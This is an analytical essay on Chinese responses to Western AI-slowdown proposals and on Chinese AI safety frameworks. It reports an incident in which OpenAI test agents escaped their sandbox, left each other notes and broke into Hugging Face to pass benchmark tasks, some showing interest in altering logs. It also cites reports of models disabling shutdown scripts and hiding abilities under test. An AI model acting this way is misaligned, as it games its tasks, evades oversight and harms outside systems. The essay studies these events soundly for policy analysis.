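The post is good evidence that distrust of Anthropic has reached people who build frontier models, and that a researcher could express it in extreme terms without his employer or the censors removing the post. It is weaker evidence that they see safety as a way to contain China. In the passages Zhang translates, Liu does not mention chip controls or American policy towards China, and he distrusts OpenAI as well. He objects to a few companies owning the most powerful technology, as many American critics do.

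Liu's fear also resembles Amodei's, since both think it would be catastrophic if the wrong people got the most advanced AI first. Liu gives the same reason for continuing his work that Anthropic gave for dropping its promise to pause. He wrote that if he slowed down or sabotaged his own work, other companies' models would advance anyway, so he had no choice but to join the arms race.

People open a post containing a Hitler comparison for many reasons, and those who comment on a DeepSeek researcher's blog probably already admire DeepSeek. DeepSeek's staff also have their own grievance against Anthropic, a competitor that had accused the company of distillation. Liu wrote the next day that the post was not meant to attack Anthropic and that the views were only his. Zhang's claim that Chinese engineers now see only anti-Chinese ideology in the American labs is based on such posts and on conversations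 with people in the field, not on a survey.

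## Accepting the danger and refusing the slowdown

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, an American company that stores and shares AI models. Nobody had told them to. Dario Amodei later gave the attack as one of his two reasons for slowing AI development. Chinese newspapers and security specialists also took it seriously, but they recommended better defences and tighter control of agents.

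Many Chinese experts seem to believe that frontier AI is dangerous but oppose slowing its development, and these views are compatible. A foreign negotiator who hears only the opposition could easily conclude that they do not believe in the risk, and then waste time trying to convince them of it.

### What the agents did

OpenAI's researchers had run about 1,200 agents on a benchmark built from real software flaws to measure how well AI can exploit them. According to ChinaTalk, some tasks were close to impossible, and the highly persistent agents looked for other ways to succeed. They got out of their closed test environment, left each other notes and reached the open internet. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) explains that the agents attacked Hugging Face to find out how to pass the tests. OpenAI said the agents ran on GPT-5.6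 Sol and on a more capable model it had not released.

The damage was limited. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the intruder reached some internal datasets and credentials, and that Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models. The company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thought his staff had caught the attack before "the initiating humans" became involved. A day after the article was published, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible.

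The agents' conduct was more alarming than the damage. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published an independent investigation on 26 August, the same day OpenAI released its own report. None of the agents had alerted a human, and METR found that at least a fifth showed interest in altering records of their actions. Both reports came out in Chinese and English, so Chinese writers did not have to rely on summaries like those that had made Amodei's earlier essays seem milder than they were.

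### Whom Chinese coverage blamed

Science and Technology Daily reported on the investigations on 29 August. It repeated OpenAI's description of the incident as a "warning", stressed that no human had directly ordered the attack, and asked how developers could detect such behaviour in time and stop agents from amplifying risks by working together. ChinaTalk found the language strong but neutral and technical, with no policy proposals. In May the same newspaper had attributed an Anthropic policy paper to anxiety, but it treated the break-in as a problem for the whole industry rather than using OpenAI's embarrassment to attack American labs again.

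In a separate article, the newspaper interviewed Huang Wenhong, a cybersecurity researcher at an institute under the industry ministry. Huang advised using AI to fight AI by detecting suspicious behaviour at machine speed, isolating agents automatically, and treating every agent as a possible insider threat with restricted privileges. This advice fully accepts the danger but calls for more AI development, at least in defence.

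Zhou Hongyi, co-founder of the security company Qihoo 360, worried most about the agents' persistence. A human hacker who fails several hundred times may get tired or decide that the target is not worth the effort, but an agent can fail ten thousand times, adjust its approach after each failure, and still get in. Zhou wanted companies to set limits in advance on an agent's running time, computing power, permissions and network access, with an automatic cut-off if it behaved abnormally. Qihoo 360 could presumably profit from selling such protection, but the advice is still sensible.

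State-led channels on the social platform Weibo promoted hashtags that blamed OpenAI, such as "OpenAI lost control of its model". According to ChinaTalk, Beijing did not necessarily order this, since Chinese media know that nationalism attracts readers.

In a commentary of 30 August, Yuyuan Tantian, the account linked to the state broadcaster, blamed an ideological "American disease", in which a technology elite uses its belief in artificial general intelligence, together with talk of democracy, to justify deciding humanity's future from Silicon Valley. The passages ChinaTalk translates concern Anthropic rather than OpenAI's agents. The commentary does not deny that AI can be dangerous, but calls for a "scientific definition that both sides can accept" to separate real threats from commercial competition. It argues that if an American company writes the definition, that company's competitors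 will always be on the "unsafe" side.

That is a reasonable objection to letting Anthropic decide which companies are safe. It applies less to the Hugging Face case, because any definition of a safety failure that Beijing or Washington is likely to propose would include agents breaking into another company's computers without orders.

These commentators variously blamed the technology, OpenAI and American ideology. In the extracts ChinaTalk translates, none of them blamed the speed of AI development.

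### The Chinese model that helped

Hugging Face's security team first tried to analyse the attack with a leading American model, but the model's safeguards blocked the work. The company complained that such models "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". It then used GLM-5.2, an open model from the Beijing company Z.ai, to go through more than 17,000 log entries. Because Hugging Face ran the model on its own computers, no provider could refuse the request or suspend its account.

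Xinhua wrote that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 had "saved the day", and the security think tank Anquan Neican concluded that Chinese models were better than American ones at cyber defence. How much the model contributed is disputed. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face told CNBC that the company had used the model to analyse the attack and had contained it "very quickly". The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who read both investigations closely, saw no evidence that open models had provided significant defence in real time. ChinaTalk concludes that the model mostly helped to establish afterwards what had happened.

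Even if GLM-5.2 was decisive, that was because it was open, and an American open model of similar quality might have worked as well. Zhou made much the same point when he told Chinese companies that the main lesson was that banks, hospitals and security firms need models they can run and control themselves, not that domestic models had beaten American ones.

Americans also drew conclusions that suited them. David Sacks said the safeguards had "actually impaired defensive security" and that there was no reason to restrict American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without difficulty. Delangue, whose business depends on open models, praised them for letting his staff work "without asking anyone's permission". Sherman took the incident as a warning against banning Chinese models in the United States, because a ban would have deprived an American company of a tool it needed.

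The incident shows that safeguards can fail the people they are supposed to protect. It does not show that models with fewer safeguards make the world safer, because a model that will examine malicious code for a defender will probably do so for a criminal, who does not have to ask permission either. The incident gave Chinese readers who already doubted American safety governance two failures to point to. The agents had got out of OpenAI's tests, and another lab's safety rules had then obstructed the victim.

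### From danger to slowdown

Someone can think frontier AI is dangerous and oppose a slowdown without contradiction. The case for a slowdown also requires that safety work is falling behind, that more time would help it catch up, that the slowdown would bind the developers creating the danger, and that no narrower rule would achieve the same result with fewer drawbacks.

Many Chinese objections are about motives and don't address the argument for slowing down. In September, Global Times granted that "legitimate safety concerns around AI require global discussion" before accusing American executives of protecting their market dominance. A slowdown proposed for selfish reasons could still make everyone safer. Objections about who creates the danger, or about narrower rules, are more serious because they would apply even if Amodei were sincere.

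A slowdown has opponents outside China too. *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) reports that, on the day in September when the Chinese foreign ministry warned against fear-mongering, Donald Trump wrote that the only guardrail the United States needed was a strong and smart president.

### Eric Xu's case for catching up first

Eric Xu (Xu Zhijun), a rotating chairman of the technology company Huawei, gave the clearest reply to Amodei from industry. Kuai Keji (快科技) reported it on 8 October in *美国巨头们呼吁放缓AI开发：华为回应中国模型更弱反而需要加快* (2026), under a headline describing Chinese models as weaker and therefore needing to speed up. Xu said that people in China probably feel the risks of AI much less than the American industry does. He said Chinese developers' first task is to catch up, and that they will be able to sense the dangers of the most capable models only when their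 own technology is advanced enough. He expected them to then naturally reach the same judgement as the leading American labs.

Xu acknowledged the risks and said the industry must balance development against risk control and make sure people use AI for good. Unnamed industry commentators quoted in the article agreed with his priorities. They thought the two countries' companies differed because they were at different stages, and that it suited China to close the technical gap before turning to risk control.

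The core of his argument is sound. If the most capable models create most of the danger, slowing the less capable ones achieves little. A Chinese lab that held back in October would not have stopped OpenAI's agents in July. Huawei also has an interest in the conclusion, since it sells AI chips to Chinese companies that are trying to catch up.

People in the industry disagree about how far behind China is. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* reports that Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, told a Beijing conference in January 2026 that a Chinese company had a less than 20% chance of overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years. Tang Jie of Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) warned that the gap might be widening. They and other executives blamed a shortage of computing power and American chip controls. Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the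 US' lead is widening* (2026) includes one analyst's suggestion that the executives were lobbying Beijing to let them buy foreign chips, which would give them a reason to sound pessimistic.

Five months later, Tang's company, Z.ai, released GLM-5.2, which Business Insider reported was on par with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. If so, Z.ai had roughly matched the OpenAI model that came just before GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models behind the July attack. Shen's *China leads US in everyday AI apps but firms are overvalued* reports an estimate that China was only "100 days behind" in frontier capability. Amodei puts the gap at 6 to 12 months.

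These estimates allow a rough test of the catch-up argument. If Chinese labs are 100 days behind, they would have had models comparable to those in the July attack by late October, about two weeks after Kuai Keji reported Xu's remarks. If they are 6 to 12 months behind, they would have them between January and July 2027. The lag behind unreleased American models must be longer, but a company that waits until it feels the danger may still have little time to prepare for it.

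Catching up also shortens the time between the first warning signs and serious danger. Suppose the leading lab takes six months to go from the first troubling behaviour to a model that could do serious damage. A follower advancing one and a half times as fast would take four. It could make up for the lost time by learning from the leader, and Amodei hopes that competitors will adopt the safety methods Anthropic publishes. But Chinese companies would then have to study the risk before they experienced it. Huang and Zhou have shown that this is possible, since both understood what OpenAI's agents had done without needing a frontier model from their own country.

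A late discovery could be especially costly for developers such as Z.ai that cannot recall the models they have published.

Xu's forecast that Chinese companies will become cautious once they reach the frontier is also a weak assurance. It commits them to nothing today, and Xu names no test result or incident that would make a company hold back. By then, Chinese and American labs would be level and competition would be fiercest. Even Anthropic, which is already at the frontier, has not promised restraint under those conditions. Its revised safety policy does not require a delay when a close rival has weak or secret protections.

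Others use the opposite premise to explain why China will not slow down. Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026) cites Stanford's AI Index, in which the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 39 points in March 2026, and questions whether a country so close to the leader would agree to slow down. The points appear to be ratings from blind comparisons of chatbots' answers. On the usual scale, a 39-point lead means that people prefer the American answer about 56% of the time. These ratings are weak evidence of which country's agents could break into a company's systems, so China's models could be nearly as good at conversation and still be well behind in the abilities that worry Amodei.

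### What the labs disclosed on 30 November

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei said that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January to allow time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he was ready to postpone pretraining further if necessary. As an experiment, Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving its successors.

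Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from the teams that advance its models' capabilities to projects such as alignment. This at least partly answers the demand by Wang Huanchao of the Tencent Research Institute that labs disclose what they spend on safety. The reassignment is also harder to dismiss than a changed date, because those employees are no longer making the next model more capable.

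Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Relative to China, the delay matters more if the American lead is smaller. Six weeks is about 12 to 23 percent of a lead of 6 to 12 months, but 42 percent of a lead of 100 days. Chinese commentators who say their country has almost caught up should therefore see the delay as a larger sacrifice than those who agree with Xu.

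Commenters on the online forum LessWrong debated whether the delay was real. Under StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one suggested that Anthropic might simply have finished pretraining one set of models and be spending the time on later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that if Anthropic were presenting planned work as a pause, an employee would probably expose it. Outsiders can't settle this from public information, though the evaluators now working inside the company might be able to.

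A third commenter, Roger Dearnaley, thought Anthropic had room to slow down because American labs had made distillation harder and Chinese companies were falling behind as a result. This is a guess, but Amodei's own argument is similar. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises Amodei's answer to the objection that China will catch up, which is that Washington has other ways to restrain China and America's lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz agrees, and supports the three bills Amodei wants Congress to pass for this purpose. A Chinese reader could accept that Anthropic had really slowed down and still resent the controls Amodei relies on to keep China from catching up.

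On the same day, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an OpenAI essay, *People must remain in control of the future*. They called it imperative to keep building smarter AI, but also wanted limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explains that a lab would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and that the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. OpenAI suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text.

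A lab in Beijing could calculate perplexity as easily as one in San Francisco, provided both used the same text. But perplexity measures a general ability, and two models with the same score could behave very differently when given an impossible task. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obeyed it, or what would happen to labs that didn't.

They also wrote that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI had an urgent practical reason to pause, because an agent had escaped from a test environment, whereas Amodei described Anthropic's delay as purely precautionary. If Amodei's account is accurate, Anthropic's delay is better evidence of willingness to give something up before an accident forces the decision.

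### The reply from Hong Kong

Two days later, senior Chinese AI experts discussed the essays at the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum in Hong Kong. *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) relays the South China Morning Post's report on the debate. Gao Wen, director of the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and a member of the national strategic advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount". *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as warning against restrictions imposed "simply because of one concern or another".

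Gao did accept some restrictions. He thought regulators should focus on making AI trustworthy and restrict only systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals.

Gong Ke, who heads a research institute on China's AI development strategy, said evidence and market forces should set the pace of AI development, rather than powerful people with vested interests. He proposed civil aviation as a model, where strict safety rules have not stopped innovation, and called for mandatory reporting of AI incidents.

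Gong's proposal is weakest where it relies on market forces. In July, OpenAI's agents did their damage at Hugging Face, which had to investigate and repair it. When outsiders bear part of the cost of an accident, competition gives a developer too little reason to prevent one.

Aviation is a better model, but it is stricter than Gong's use of it suggests. Regulators take years to certify a new airliner before it can carry passengers, and they can ground it later. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, China's regulator was the first to ground the plane, in March 2019, and American regulators kept it out of service for about 20 months. Similar rules for frontier AI would slow development, even if nobody called it pacing. Amodei had used the same comparison in June to argue for mandatory testing and a government power to block releases.

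Gong also said that AI is an engineering system built by people, not an uncontrollable force of nature. Here too he was close to Amodei, who rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" and argued that the size of the risk depends on the choices developers and governments make. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. The same complaint applies to Gong, because engineers can build a system without understanding it well enough to control it.

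The moderator, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, was more cautious. He warned that the companies building the leading models might not know in advance when a model would cross the limits they had set.

Xue's warning is more revealing than the other remarks because it supports the case of the American executives whose proposal the other speakers were rejecting. An official adviser, by contrast, takes no risk by putting development first. Xue also has access to decision-makers, and the Carnegie Endowment describes him as an important outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet.

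### Whether targeted limits are enough

Xue's warning is the main difficulty for Gao's position. A rule against systems that exceed their design limits works only if someone can identify those systems before they do harm. Such a rule would have covered OpenAI's agents, but OpenAI discovered that they exceeded their limits only when it lost control of them.

Gao's wording also fits conventional engineering better than it fits AI. Engineers calculate the load a bridge can carry before they build it. But developers of a frontier model learn much of what it can do by testing it after training, so the model has no complete set of design limits for a regulator to enforce.

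One answer is to place the limits around the model, as Zhou recommends, so that an agent cannot do much damage even if nobody has predicted its behaviour. This would require less sacrifice than a slowdown and would help with today's agents. But OpenAI had also meant to confine its agents, and more capable models will presumably be better at finding gaps in such limits. Another answer is to leave a margin for error by holding back every model above a certain capability until its developer shows that it is safe. That would address Xue's concern, but it is essentially what Altman and Brockman proposed, and it would slow frontier development whenever safety work fell behind.

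Whether Gao is right therefore depends largely on how well people can predict what a model will do. If tests become reliable, regulators can restrict a few dangerous systems and leave the rest alone. Until then, a targeted limit will either miss some dangerous systems or become so broad that it works like a slowdown.

The two sides are closer on recursive self-improvement. The Hong Kong panellists agreed that the industry was already dealing with it. Gao would restrict systems that rewrite their own goals, and Amodei wants a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over the work of building its successors. These categories differ, since a model could build a more capable successor with the same goals. But both men would restrict a particular kind of development and oppose a general halt, which Amodei calls "infeasible and undesirable".

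### Chinese support for a pause and for red lines

Some Chinese experts have supported slowing down. South China Morning Post's *Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others* reported in 2023 that a group from mainland China and Hong Kong thought progress was "too fast" and agreed with the open letter calling for a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4. Huang Tiejun of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence signed the letter, although other practitioners said it was spreading fear.

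That pause would mainly have held back OpenAI and its American competitors while Chinese labs caught up, because no Chinese lab had a model as capable as GPT-4 at the time. The supporters may well have been sincere, but their position required no sacrifice from Chinese companies. A shared slowdown in 2026 would bind Chinese labs too, so it is a harder test of Chinese support than the 2023 letter was.

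A red line bans a specified capability or behaviour. It is less restrictive than a pause because developers can still advance as fast as they like in every other direction. Gao's restriction on systems that rewrite their own goals is a red line, even though he presented it as part of an argument against slowing down. A Chinese scientist can therefore support red lines without contradicting the official emphasis on development, and support for red lines does not imply support for pacing.

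Experts who want stricter limits can reach the leadership through the China AI Safety and Development Association, which was formed to represent China in discussions of frontier AI risk. Its members include former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, Xue, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. The Carnegie Endowment says the association gives influential experts with government connections a formal platform. Membership does not show that any of them favours slowing down, but a change in China's position could well start with people like them.

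It is less clear what would persuade them or Gao. Logogram found that some leading Chinese scientists recognise the dangers of AI but that the details of their views seem "somewhat fuzzy", perhaps because those views have not been tested in serious debate. Xu did name a condition, that Chinese companies reach the frontier. ChinaTalk cites Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who thinks China will act only when it sees AI safety as a domestic priority, much as it came to see climate policy a decade ago.

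The mandatory reporting Gong proposed might bring that moment forward. He wanted China and the United States to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which incidents developers must disclose. Chinese labs would then have to record even minor escapes by their own agents, and officials could learn how common escapes are without waiting for a Chinese incident like the one involving Hugging Face.

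## What Chinese institutions have adopted from Western practice

Chinese labs, research institutes and standards bodies have adopted several safety practices that Western labs developed, including some of Anthropic's. Adoption is a different kind of evidence from commentary because it takes much more work than dismissing a lab's safety policy as marketing. An institute that spends months building something similar presumably thinks the method is useful.

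Chinese institutions can adopt a Western lab's safety methods without trusting the lab. A laboratory in Shanghai, for example, can test its models against danger thresholds, as Anthropic does, and still believe that Anthropic talks about safety to raise its share price. The laboratory runs the tests itself, so its results do not depend on Anthropic's honesty. Honesty would matter in an agreement where each side tested its own models and relied on the other's results.

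### The Alliance commitments

Sixteen companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Zhipu, or Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among them. The organisers had approached other Chinese companies beforehand. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) suggests that their absence did not necessarily mean they lacked interest.

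In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a set of AI Safety Commitments through China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a consortium guided by the industry ministry. They promised to red-team their models for severe threats, to be open about the models' capabilities and limits, and to set up internal bodies responsible for security. The Seoul signatories had promised much the same, sometimes in identical words, and Singer concludes that the Seoul commitments directly inspired the Chinese text.

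Singer also explains why the companies did not simply sign the Seoul text. Ideas last longer in Chinese policy if officials can trace them to Chinese origins, so China often launches a domestic version before joining an international one. It announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the British-led Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in November 2023.

The Chinese commitments include more on data security than the Seoul text and add a line on open-source models. They lack the core of the Seoul text, in which companies agreed to define intolerable risks and decide in advance what to do if a model came close to them. Singer suggests that red lines looked too restrictive when Beijing wanted to show that it was embracing AI. The omission matters because a promise to act on a bad test result is much harder to keep than a promise to test, since it could mean giving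 up the company's next release.

The signatories renewed the commitments in July 2025, without DeepSeek, and put slightly more emphasis on frontier risks, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* Thirteen companies have also signed commitments on AI agent safety through the Alliance, according to *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter by the Beijing organisation Concordia AI.

Such voluntary pledges can turn into law. Working groups of the Alliance made recommendations in 2019 and 2020 that became the basis for China's binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A Chinese company that signs an Alliance pledge may therefore learn early what the law will later require, which gives it a reason to sign whether or not it worries about catastrophe.

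### The Shanghai thresholds

The clearest written evidence of borrowing comes from the Shanghai AI Laboratory. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) sets out the view of the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, that safety should keep pace with capability (a 45-degree line on a graph). It proposes "red lines" for outcomes that developers must prevent and "yellow lines" that warn when a model is approaching a red line. It cites existing methods such as Anthropic's responsible scaling policies and describes the yellow line as a way to "complement and extend" them.

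In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI turned this into a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, and they published a second version a year later. The red lines cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. Developers can release a model in the green zone with standard precautions. A model in the yellow zone requires stronger safeguards and special authorisation, and one in the red zone requires extraordinary measures, such as restrictions on development or use.

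The laboratory also published test results in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which covered seven areas of risk and found no model in the red zone. No model had crossed a yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research, but most had crossed one for persuasion. An update by Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), published under the same title, covered five areas. These reports are a substantive step, because testing takes staff and computing power and the results can annoy Chinese companies. However, the laboratory cannot make any developer act on them.

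The idea of thresholds has since spread beyond Shanghai. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, a report for the World Internet Conference (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), recommends that developers test for dangerous capabilities before deployment, set thresholds in advance and keep the means to shut a system down. Contributors included staff from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and MiniMax, as well as Gong Ke, who told the Hong Kong forum that evidence and market forces should set the pace of AI. The report does not represent the position of any contributor, and one of its three leaders works at Cambridge, so it is better evidence of a shared vocabulary than of company policy.

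### A Western policy and a Chinese framework compared

In November 2026, Concordia AI and Z.ai adapted the Shanghai thresholds to open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Because developers cannot monitor or recall such models after release, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) sets a lower threshold for what counts as dangerous. It also calls on developers to test what a well-funded attacker could build from the weights, as well as the released model.

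Meta is a good comparison because it has also published the weights of leading models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the main passage of a policy whose wording matches Meta's.

| | Meta's Frontier AI Framework (2025) | Concordia AI and Z.ai's framework (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of Meta's threat scenarios | Red lines for outcomes such as serious cyber or biological harm, with a wider safety margin because the weights are public |
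| Trigger | Meta judges that the model has reached this threshold and that it cannot reduce the risk | Evaluation, including attempts to strip out the safeguards, shows that the model has crossed a red line |
| Required action | Stop development | Suspend or postpone release and evaluate the model again |
| Enforcement | Meta enforces the policy on itself and can rewrite it | None, since developers choose whether to follow the recommendations |

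Meta's required action is stricter, because a developer that only suspends a release can continue to train the model and use it internally. Meta's threshold is looser, because a model that made an attack easier would not "uniquely enable" it if criminals could already carry it out with other tools. Tse and colleagues also compare each model with what is already available, but they warn that small increases in risk can add up over many releases that each look acceptable.

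Their threshold is harder to check than it appears in the table. Developers are asked to judge whether a model's capability, its likely attackers and the settings where it will be used together exceed what society can withstand, and two honest evaluators could easily disagree. A society with good cyber defences can tolerate a more capable model than one without them, but published weights are available to both, so the threshold should depend on what the less prepared society can withstand.

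The framework adopts the Shanghai red lines for loss of control but omits loss of control from its list of ways open weights increase risk. Tse and colleagues say they found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes this danger worse, and they promise to revise the list if new evidence appears. Their position is debatable, since a company can switch off a misbehaving model on its own servers but not thousands of downloaded copies. Z.ai also has a commercial interest in this position, because open models are a large part of its business.

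Both documents are weakest in the last row. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from a nonprofit that works to reduce extreme risks, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Chinese institutions have thus adopted the thresholds and tests while these labs are retreating from the most demanding promise attached to them.

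### Why China's safety institute does not test models

Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes as new government bodies that test models. China's counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) call it more of a coalition, whose main job is to represent China abroad and advise the government. Its Chinese name describes it as a "research network", and its listed address and telephone number are at Tsinghua University.

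A coalition lets the Chinese government avoid choosing one institution over its rivals and take part in foreign discussions without imposing tests that might slow Chinese developers. Canada, France and India also built their institutes out of existing organisations. Several of the association's members test models, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry. But Singer and colleagues say the quality of such tests is sometimes unclear, and no member is responsible for testing every leading Chinese model.

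The association is also the sceptics' best example of China adopting Western safety practices to gain international standing. Its founders launched it on the sidelines of the Paris AI summit and introduced it in English as "China's version of an AI Safety Institute". Singer and colleagues, who interviewed dozens of people, think the government backed it mainly because it wanted a place in global discussions. If the sceptics are right, we should expect China to create institutions and issue statements that are visible abroad, but to impose few limits that affect its own companies.

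Singer and colleagues do not dismiss the association on these grounds. They think the experts who built it are sincerely worried about catastrophic risk, and that the association gives them more influence at home. A government that joins for prestige may also be embarrassed later if it has no tests to show. A practice can bring prestige and still be sincere, which limits both the sceptical account and the Fudan argument that Anthropic uses safety as a brand.

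### The third AI Safety Governance Framework

The Chinese government published the third edition of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026, the same day its foreign ministry warned against fear-mongering about AI. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) reports that the launch took place at the opening of Cybersecurity Week in Jinan. The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, wrote the framework under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration and has updated it every year since 2024.

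Much of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) would be familiar to Western safety researchers. The committee treats AI agents as a separate category of risk and warns that they may start cyberattacks on their own while pursuing a legitimate task. It also says that AI is beginning to accelerate its own development through recursive self-improvement, and that people need to watch whether the technology will exceed their ability to foresee and control it.

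TC260 also uses familiar evidence. Citing industry reports, it describes models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, hid their abilities when they noticed a test, and broke into a real outside system to get a better score. The last example closely matches what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face in July, though the committee names no company. Chinese officials seem willing to rely on what American labs and their evaluators disclose about failures, even though they may distrust the labs' motives. TC260 could not have investigated OpenAI's systems itself, so it needs some trust in the source, which is easier when a company reports something embarrassing about itself.

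Some of this came from within China. Zheng Nanning, a scientist who had briefed the party's Politburo on AI, warned in July 2025 that recursive self-improvement could lead to loss of control, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. That was almost a year before Anthropic published its paper on the subject. TC260 also took its principle on loss of control almost word for word from a speech by Xi Jinping in July 2026, which MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes. Xi called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent abuse, and lower officials can safely repeat a warning once he has given it.

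The committee combines these warnings with China's own priorities. It makes promoting AI innovation "the first priority" and lists other countries' export controls among the risks to the supply chain. It criticises closed models because their developers alone design the safeguards and outsiders can hardly audit them. It criticises open models just as directly, because users can remove the safeguards and developers cannot repair every copy.

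TC260 also grades risk differently from the Western labs. The labs' policies start from what a model can do, whereas TC260 considers how intelligent an AI system is, how widely people use it and in what setting. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* describes five risk levels based on these factors in the previous edition of the framework. This approach suits a hospital chatbot or a traffic system, but it works less well for a model that a lab uses only to build its successor, because such a model has few users and no public role, however capable it is.

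### Rules that companies must follow

The framework is not law. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar, said regulators can still measure companies against it, in a television interview that 华侨网 republished as *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). The Carnegie Endowment thought the second edition might preview future standards and rules.

Chinese companies must also obey other rules, which is the main difference from the Western arrangements they have borrowed from. Since 2022 the Cyberspace Administration has required companies to register recommendation algorithms that could influence public opinion. The 2023 rules on generative AI extended this requirement to public services such as chatbots and added a security assessment. If a company ignores these rules, regulators can suspend its service. Western labs also face some binding rules, including California's SB 53, but they can drop their own safety policies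 without anyone taking their products offline.

Strong enforcement does not help much if the rules cover the wrong dangers. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) found that Chinese labs treat safety as compliance and that regulators concentrate on content. So the state can stop a company from launching a chatbot that says something politically unacceptable, but it has no published threshold for when a model is too good at hacking or biology. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI have proposed such thresholds but cannot enforce them. If the Cyberspace Administration made these thresholds a condition of registration, China would have a stricter system than any Western lab has imposed on itself.

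Recent legal changes have gone only a little way towards this. China's revised Cybersecurity Law mentions AI but adds no new requirements, according to AI Safety in China. In an opinion issued in autumn 2026, the Supreme People's Court said that the provider of a generative AI program is liable for harm only if it was at fault. According to the court's official commentary, developers owe more care as their systems become more autonomous (Yablonskaya, 2026, *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*). A company accused of carelessness could presumably defend itself by showing that it had followed TC260's voluntary framework, so the opinion gives companies a financial reason to follow it.

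State control may also explain why Chinese companies write so little policy of their own. A lab that published stricter limits than the government's could seem to be criticising the government, so it is safer to wait for instructions. This is a guess about motives, but it fits what the companies have published.

### Evidence that companies comply

Chinese companies have a poor record of keeping their pledges. AI Frontiers found in 2025 that no Chinese signatory of the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, although compliance elsewhere was patchy too. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 developers with published frontier safety policies, including Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates, but no Chinese company. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) compared five Western policies and listed no document for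 DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. By June 2026 those three companies still had not published a framework.

The Future of Life Institute asked seven experts to grade nine companies for its summer 2026 index. The panel included Zeng Yi, who directs an AI safety institute in Beijing. These are the results for seven of the companies:

| Company | Overall grade and score (out of 4.3) | Current harms | Risk assessment | Existential safety |
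|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C | C+ | D+ |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D- | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | C- | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | C- | F | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | F | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D- | F | F |

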